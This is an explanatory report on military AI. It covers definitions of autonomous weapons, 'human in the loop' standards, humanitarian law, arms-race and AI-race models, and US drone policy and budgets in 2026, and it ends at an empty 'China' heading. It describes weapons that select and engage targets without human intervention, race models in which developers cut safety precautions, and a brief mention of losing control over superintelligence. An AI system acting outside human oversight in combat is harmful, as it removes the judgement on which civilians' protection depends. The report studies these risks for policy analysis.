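# Military AI: arms racing, the loss of human oversight in combat, and the verification of autonomous weapons rules

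## What autonomous weapons and human control mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work soldiers and officers used to do. Much of this work is routine, such as planning supplies or translating documents. The dispute is over the use of software in attacks, where it now searches sensor data for targets, ranks them, proposes which to strike and steers weapons onto them. Some weapons select and attack targets without further human help once a person has switched them on. States have discussed these autonomous weapons at United Nations talks since 2014 and still have not agreed on a definition.

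Autonomous weapons existed before the debate about them. A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle presses on it, and nobody decides at that moment whether the person is a soldier. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and some armoured vehicles have similar protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to strengthen the law of war, counts all of these as autonomous weapons or as weapons with an autonomous mode. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have mostly used such weapons, other than mines, against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator watching.

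It is unclear whether more sophisticated autonomous weapons have killed anyone in battle. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) gives the example that UN reports usually mention, a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone that allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. States and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether the drone acted autonomously.

### One attack, step by step

Military planners call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. In a hypothetical case, rockets have been landing on a brigade's supply depot, and the brigade's staff want to find the launcher.

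A surveillance drone films a stretch of woodland. Software can detect possible targets by marking every warm, vehicle-sized shape in the video. It can then compare each shape with stored examples and identify one as a rocket launcher, with a score for how closely it matches. The staff may have forty marked objects from several drones, so the software ranks them, putting launchers ahead of lorries. It then recommends that a particular artillery battery fire a particular type of shell at the launcher within ten minutes, before it moves. A person approves or rejects the recommendation. If the attack goes ahead, software can aim the weapon, track the launcher as it drives off and choose when to fire. It can then compare pictures of the site from before and after the strike to estimate whether the launcher still works.

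Software can be used at any of those points, but the choice of target matters most legally and politically. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon as only "semi-autonomous" as long as an operator decides which individual targets, or which specific groups of targets, to attack. The weapon's software may still acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in.

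People do nearly all the work in an attack with a remote-controlled weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. The drone also needs a continuous radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. Most drones are useless without that link, which is one of the main practical reasons for giving them autonomy.

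A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. The weapon that then carries out the attack can be an ordinary howitzer. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets itself after a person has activated it.

| Step | Remote-controlled drone | Decision-support system with an ordinary weapon | Autonomous weapon system |
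|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying | People watching video | Software, with or without a human check | Software |
| Choosing the target | A person | A person, from the software's recommendations | Software, from whatever fits its instructions |
| Aiming and firing | A person, by radio | The weapon's crew | Software |
| What is left to the person | Every step | Accepting or rejecting the recommendation | When and where to activate the weapon |

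Writers often describe human control by where the person is relative to a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop an attack, but the weapon attacks if nobody intervenes. A human out of the loop has no role after the weapon is activated. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, matches these positions to the directive's terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have one on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have one out of the loop.

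These labels describe where a person comes in the sequence but not how well they do their part. An officer who studies an hour of video before approving a strike and one who approves a list of recommended targets at a few seconds each are both in the loop.

### Two definitions and a drone that loses its link

The Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which can attack without further input. The ICRC's definition also starts from selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, but adds how this happens. Sensors detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force if the reading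 matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

Neither definition depends on whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence or how sophisticated it is. The directive does not apply to mines, whereas the ICRC treats them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The directive is internal policy, and its categories determine which American weapons need a special review by senior officials. The ICRC uses its definition to set out what it wants a treaty to cover.

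A borderline case shows how the definitions work. An operator flies an attack drone towards a road, sees a tank, marks it as the target and orders the attack. Seconds before impact, jamming cuts the radio link, so nobody can stop the drone. The software keeps the tank in the camera's view, steers towards it and detonates the charge.

Under the directive, this drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selected an individual target and the software then supplied what the glossary calls terminal guidance. The drone isn't autonomous under the ICRC's definition either, because "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The operator was no longer involved at the end, but both definitions depend on who chose the target.

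Suppose instead that the designers have programmed the drone to attack the next tank it sees if the first disappears behind a barn. Such a drone chooses from a general class of targets, so it is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. If the designers did not intend this and the software mistook one tank for another, the drone would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, and the attack would be a failure, because the directive's definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage.

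Or suppose the operator marks a column of six tanks and leaves the software to pick one. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group" in the directive's glossary, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. The ICRC's text gives no clear answer, because a person chose the column but the software chose the tank. The directive even classes missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view. So a weapon's class can depend on how its crew use it, as well as on how it is built.

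States similarly disagree over single words in the definition of autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among those who reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude too many weapons.

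Decision-support systems fall outside the ICRC's definition, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Bondar and Mande of CSIS object that the decision to strike is moving into software that directs many weapons at once, and they want the US definition to include any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. Taken strictly, their wording would still exclude a program that only makes recommendations. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to rewriting them. Human judgement can be lost whether or not a system meets the definition, because a person who approves whatever the screen proposes has given up much the same judgement as a person who switches on an autonomous weapon.

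### What the law requires a person to judge

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon is used. The first edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers the three rules most relevant here.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They must spare civilians, unless and for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Attackers must therefore judge what people are doing and why. A civilian who steals rifles from a base to help the enemy temporarily loses legal protection, but one who steals them for personal gain keeps it. A soldier putting down a weapon and raising both hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder one. Objects can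 change status too, so a civilian lorry is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front but not after that use ends.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The person responsible has to forecast both and weigh them against each other, although there is no common unit for measuring civilian deaths and a destroyed radar. Both forecasts go out of date. A street that is empty at dawn may be crowded at noon, and destroying a radar may matter a great deal during an air offensive and hardly at all a week later.

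The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Someone therefore has to keep paying attention after giving the order, and in the ICRC's view, instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own.

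The user of an autonomous weapon has to make all of these judgements when activating it. Because the user cannot assess one particular strike, the ICRC holds that they must assess every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and time it is active. That seems manageable for a gun covering open sea for an hour, but not for a drone roaming a city for a day. The ICRC therefore wants new treaty limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. States disagree about how many of these limits already follow from existing law.

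The drone that lost its link also poses a problem for human control, although it isn't autonomous under either definition. If a family runs towards the tank after the jamming begins, nobody can call off the attack.

### Two standards of human control

Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control". The phrase has no settled definition, but its supporters mean that a person must understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, and be able to judge the attack and stop it. Bruun and colleagues take it to imply constant, analytical decision making by a human. *Operationalising human control*, an essay on the military affairs website Grounded Curiosity, adds that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. Designers might therefore have to limit a weapon to the speed at which a person can make decisions.

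The US Department of Defense instead requires that its weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and commanders can exercise this judgment early, when they decide where to send a weapon, against what, and for how long. The policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and analysts often cite a US requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist.

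If thirty missiles approach a warship at once, nobody on board can assess each one before the defensive guns fire. Under the American wording, the captain's decision to switch the guns on, over open sea and against missiles only, could well be enough. Someone applying the standard of meaningful human control might also accept the guns, but would first want to know whether the crew understood what else could set them off and whether anyone could intervene in time. The two standards differ more in the case of the officer with the list of recommended targets. That officer is in the loop by any definition, but does not have meaningful control if the screen shows only a location and a score.

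The legal standing of the two phrases matters as much as their content. If humanitarian law requires human control, an attack without it is unlawful whoever carries it out, whereas a government can revise a requirement that is only national policy. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

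Other governments have mixed the two vocabularies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites British wording that includes both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", along with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". By 2025, most states at the UN talks had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but there was still disagreement about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say the law already implies such control, while the United States considers it useful guidance on how to comply.

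None of these phrases specifies how many seconds a person needs or how much they must see. Competition, speed and verification are all relevant to that gap. A state that expects its rivals to field faster weapons has a reason to field its own, and faster operations leave less time for the judgements that humanitarian law requires. A state willing to accept limits if its rivals did the same would want to check that they complied, but the difference between a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one may lie in software settings and crew procedures that outsiders cannot see.

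## How rivalry between states becomes an arms race

Two governments that want only to keep what they have can still end up arming against each other, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) gave the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. The British complained about the growing German fleet and often failed to consider how their own fleet looked to Germany.

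Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help in a single round. Whether states can stop an arms competition depends a good deal on which of these games they are playing.

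### Attack, defence and software that serves both

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to hold one's own. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can respond with one smaller still, and the build-up eventually stops. If attack is cheaper, each response is larger than the last, and in a crisis both sides may also be tempted to strike first.

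The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbours can see that it has. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon can't be told apart, because a state that only wants to be safe then buys the same arms as an aggressor. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, but that most of history has been milder, with weapons hard to tell apart but defence stronger.

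Offensive and defensive military AI are hard to tell apart. Software that recognises tanks in a video feed is as useful to a brigade crossing a border as to one defending it. Hardware gives some clues, since a short-range gun that shoots down missiles over an airfield is no use for invading another country, but outsiders cannot see a drone's software settings.

Jervis suggested that when weapons look alike, a rival's level of military spending is still important evidence of its intentions. Software weakens that evidence too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

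It is much harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. Autonomy makes jamming less effective against attack drones, but it also strengthens ships' defences against missiles. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but also the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could prevent this. The balance probably differs from weapon to weapon. Governments act on their beliefs about the balance, which can be badly wrong. European leaders before 1914 were convinced that attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

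### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described this process of action and reaction with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms −ax and −by represent the expense and fatigue of keeping arms, which hold a country back more as its arms increase. Richardson called g and h grievances. A country with a positive grievance would arm even against an unarmed neighbour, while a contented country has a negative grievance.

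Arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The two countries move towards that point only if ab > kl. If one country adds a unit of arms, the other eventually adds k/a units in response, and the first then adds l/b units for each of those. One full round multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. When ab > kl, this factor is less than 1, so each round is smaller than the last. A country that can defend itself cheaply has a low k, so this condition puts Jervis's argument about cheap defence in algebraic form.

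Each row below describes two identical countries that start with no arms, with a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and time measured in years. Only the strength of their reactions differs between rows.

| k = l | kl (against ab = 1) | Arms of each after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | 39 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
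| 1.2 | 1.44 | 11 | 86 | 319 | 2,680 | Never |

Raising the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the final level five times as high, even with the same grievances. At 1.2, there is no final level. But after one year the three pairs of countries have 8, 10 and 11 units each, so an observer with rough data could hardly tell which pair was in a runaway race.

Contented countries can also end up in an arms race. If g and h are both −10 and k and l are both 1.2, the balance point is 50 units each, but it is unstable. Two countries that start with 49 units each will disarm, but two that start with 51 each will arm without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson as saying he suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

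Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. If the two alliances were alike, the yearly increase plotted against the total should form a straight line, and it very nearly did. The slope gave k − a ≈ 0.73 per year, well inside the unstable range.

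The fit is good but rests on only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that pressure from each country's own arms industry, or a shared fear of some third country, could produce the same exponential growth. Later statistical work has found limited evidence that any pair of countries follows stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson made only modest claims for the equations as forecasts, and wrote that they describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

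They are more useful for drawing attention to the size of each side's reaction, which is hard to measure for military AI. Smith notes that x and y can stand for quality, such as the accuracy of missiles, as well as for numbers, but there is no agreed scale for the quality of targeting software. A government also reacts to its estimate of y rather than to y. If it fears underestimating a rival more than overestimating one, it will tend to guess high, which has the same effect as a larger k.

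### Why racing teams cut safety

In Richardson's model, countries compete by buying more arms. In a race to be first with a new technology, a competitor can also gain time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this for teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

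If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals this added risk, at s = µ/(en), or choose full safety if µ/(en) is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

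Armstrong and colleagues worked out two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other all the capabilities are public. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
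| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend on the chosen values, but the direction of each effect is informative. Reducing enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

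When capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is its lead divided by e. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and hardly any when it is barely ahead. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react to a close race in this way.

This result assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably the better performer wins. When luck plays a large part, public information is safer than private information, because states often find that they are too far apart for a race to be worth the risk. Public information is more dangerous only when small leads decide the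 outcome. Progress in military software probably involves a good deal of luck, so the model of Armstrong and colleagues isn't a strong argument for keeping capabilities secret.

### From building AI to fielding weapons

The basic trade-off also applies to weapons. Testing a target-recognition system in snow, in smoke and against decoys takes months, and an army that skips some of those tests gets the system sooner. Enmity and the number of competitors should matter in much the same way.

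Military competition continues after one side gains an advantage, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team wins. Their assumption might be roughly true of an AI that gave its owner decisive power. But a better drone gives an army an advantage only until the enemy copies it or finds a countermeasure, and then both sides start on the next version. Each round brings a smaller gain than winning a single decisive race, which should reduce the temptation to cut corners. But with many rounds, an army that gets away with skipping tests once may well skip them again.

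In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice any army that fields an unreliable weapon can have an accident, even if it lost the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing state affect safety as well, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's.

The harm from a faulty autonomous weapon also falls on different people, whereas the models assume that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. The weapon may well kill the soldiers who use it, so commanders have a selfish reason for testing it, which the models leave out. It may equally kill civilians near the target, whose deaths may count for little with either side. An accident that set off a wider war would be closer to the shared disaster in the models.

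Enmity (e) needs adjusting too. Armstrong and colleagues stop at e = 1 but mention that higher values are possible. The enmity of a country fighting for its survival could easily be above 1, since the country may prefer accidents with an unreliable weapon to defeat. The pressure to skip tests is therefore likely to be stronger in war than in peacetime competition.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

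In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejects the "arms race" description entirely. He describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Most investment in AI is private and has nothing to do with weapons.

Scharre then applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. For Wallace, a race requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two comparable rivals, caused by the rivalry itself. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in a race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Even doubling that sum would have raised total defence spending by less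 than 1%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wallace's test measures states' total spending on arms. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races in quantity, where states pile up more of an existing weapon, from races in quality, where they compete to be first with a new one. A race in quality can be intense without costing much, particularly when the product is software. The threshold is also slow to detect even a classic race. Before adjusting for inflation, the budgets that Richardson studied grew by 3% in 1910, 5% in 1911, 11% in 1912 and 21% in 1913, so by Wallace's standard the race that preceded the First World War started only in 1912.

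The comparison with electricity is convincing when people describe a country's entire AI industry as part of an arms race, but less so for the software that guides a particular drone. Competition in tanks can be an arms race even though competition in engines is not. Smith's definition is looser than Wallace's and requires only a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that leads both to acquire military capability competitively. Several pairs of states would meet it without an unusual rise in spending. Scharre has since kept to the original view, telling Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI was roughly 1% of the US defence budget and calling the contest with China an "adoption competition", which the military better able to absorb the technology will win.

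Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma and warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces field systems before they have finished testing them. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

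The Osprey case shows that a military will skip tests to meet a deadline, but not that foreign competition makes it do so. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre argues, plausibly, that rivalry would add to such pressure. Armed forces also have good reasons to resist such pressure, because soldiers want weapons that work. But they routinely accept a lot of risk. Accidents accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020. Slow procurement isn't much protection either. The F-35 fighter took about 25 years from first concept to operational deployment, and it still went into production before its first test flight.

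Scharre objects partly to the effect of talking about a race. Scharre had already argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In Richardson's terms, officials who keep hearing that they are in a race will react more strongly to whatever the rival does. Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry about the United States and China. They don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they warn Washington against provoking a race.

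Avoiding the term "arms race" could lead to complacency if a rival were cutting tests to get ahead, since the incentive to do so would remain. Still, the label matters less than the two sides suggest, because whether spending passes Wallace's threshold has little bearing on whether an army finishes its tests. Current budgets and programmes are better evidence of how hard states are competing.

### When self-interest favours restraint

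Most recent formal work on restraint concerns superintelligence rather than weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it makes both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. A state that puts survival first should then prefer that nobody races. This makes the race a stag hunt, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same.

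Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development, without assuming either game. Both countries tend to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, even when both would be better off slowing down together. If the risk exceeds the benefit, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

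Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate how harmful a catastrophe would have to be for two rival states to pause rather than race. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both states will race when C is below about 1.6. Above that, a state will pause if its rival does, but it will pause while its rival races only if C is above about 8.9. Between those figures, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

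In the model, a state that pauses can still win, because it in effect goes on developing the technology with full precautions. The model therefore fits weapons testing better than the word "pause" suggests. Restraint is also easier to sustain when the prize is smaller. If losing sets a state back by only 30% of the value of a safe win, then under the same formulas mutual restraint is stable even when C is zero, and one-sided restraint becomes worthwhile once C is about 2.

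But these results assume a disaster that ruins both sides, which a faulty drone does not cause. For most individual weapons, the shared harm is probably too small for the argument to work. It is more persuasive for systems whose failure could start a nuclear war. Accidents that build up over time fall between these two cases. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding cumulative shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

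Roussel and colleagues find that when rivals are unequal, under some conditions the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of development and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

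Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that even a pause that suits both sides could be unworkable if neither can verify it. For weapons, the facts to verify include how many tests an army planned and how many it completed. The American public knows those numbers for the Osprey because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated the programme. A foreign government would have no such access to a rival's test records.

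## Whether states are now in a military AI arms race

Two states can buy similar weapons at the same time without racing each other, because armies replace old equipment, manufacturers lobby for contracts, and cheap new technology tends to spread on its own. Evidence of an arms race would have to show that each state spends more or fields more weapons in response to the other, by more than these other causes explain. Both of Richardson's reaction coefficients, which measure how strongly each state responds to the other, would then be above zero.

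Timing is often the best clue to whether one state is arming in response to another. If an army starts buying interceptor drones a few months after its enemy begins mass drone attacks, the connection is fairly clear. It is much less clear when two governments publish long-term plans that both promise more AI. Such plans may also never produce weapons. After announcing an aim, a ministry has to ask for money, get at least some of it, sign contracts, take delivery and train units, and a programme can fail at any of these steps.

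### The United States

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth describes an "AI arms race" in which "speed wins", and tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

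The strategy sets up seven projects. Swarm Forge brings combat units together with technology companies to test ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Other projects cover simulation, deterrence and office work, and one offers commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. Each project had six months to give a first demonstration.

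The unclassified strategy refers only to adversaries and does not name China. Hegseth attributes the race to the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector, and wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. American companies therefore set the timetable for this part of the race, regardless of what the Chinese army does.

In the White House order of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave two reasons for speeding up AI adoption: earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", and competitors were using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The text again does not name the competitors. The order gave officials 120 days to revise procurement so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would get the most advanced models quickly. Trump also told the intelligence agencies to give priority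 to collecting information on foreign AI. Better information could correct exaggerated estimates of what rivals have, or it could alarm officials further.

Hegseth announced a larger change on 30 September 2026, a new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that it would have a four-star commander and some of the powers that normally belong to the separate services. Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

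The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable that officials issued on 30 November. They set a deadline of 4 December for sending guidance to the forces and directing the services on careers in robotics. They are to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials note that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had already voted 18–9 in June for a bill that would create a command for autonomous systems.

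The budget request for fiscal year 2027 is the strongest American evidence of a race in spending. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees the development of drones, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request consolidates all the department's unmanned efforts, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the change. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives figures that allow fairer comparisons, although the categories still don't match exactly.

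| Item | 2026 | 2027 request | Increase | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $0.23 billion received | $54.6 billion | About 240 times | The 2027 figure covers unmanned programmes across the department |
| Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion | 4 times | The 2027 figure includes supplying forces under attack |
| Autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons | $16.5 billion requested | $74.6 billion | 4.5 times | The 2027 figure includes some munitions and advanced aircraft |

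The Wall Street Journal described the increase as a tripling, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Even a tripling would far exceed normal modernisation.

But Congress has not provided the money. The administration put most of it in a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. By August, none of the congressional spending bills included the package (Forecast International, *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already said that the department might cut expensive traditional weapons to protect drone spending (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). In October, Hegseth was still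 asking for reconciliation funds (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

By November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was saying that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget instead. Drones would share that sum with other priorities, including the Golden Dome missile shield, which would get $9.4 billion according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. These changes reflect Senate votes in an election year rather than anything a rival did.

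The Pentagon has fallen short of its plans to field drones. It announced the Replicator programme in 2023 to field vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme was struggling by 2025, without a permanent home or consistent funding, and that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed it late that year. Hegseth then ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026), and three months later announced the new command. Fear of China may explain why the Pentagon keeps trying, but four arrangements in about three years suggest that much of the problem is its own organisation.

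Officials give several reasons for the spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites "increasingly aligned adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), but also criticises American forces for being slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields. At the Pentagon's budget briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to drones fighting drones in Ukraine. Industrial policy is also a factor, since the package that stalled in Congress included $40.6 billion for a programme to support defence manufacturers. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said this support was separate from the drone money, but acknowledged that buying drones in bulk also stimulates industry.

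### China

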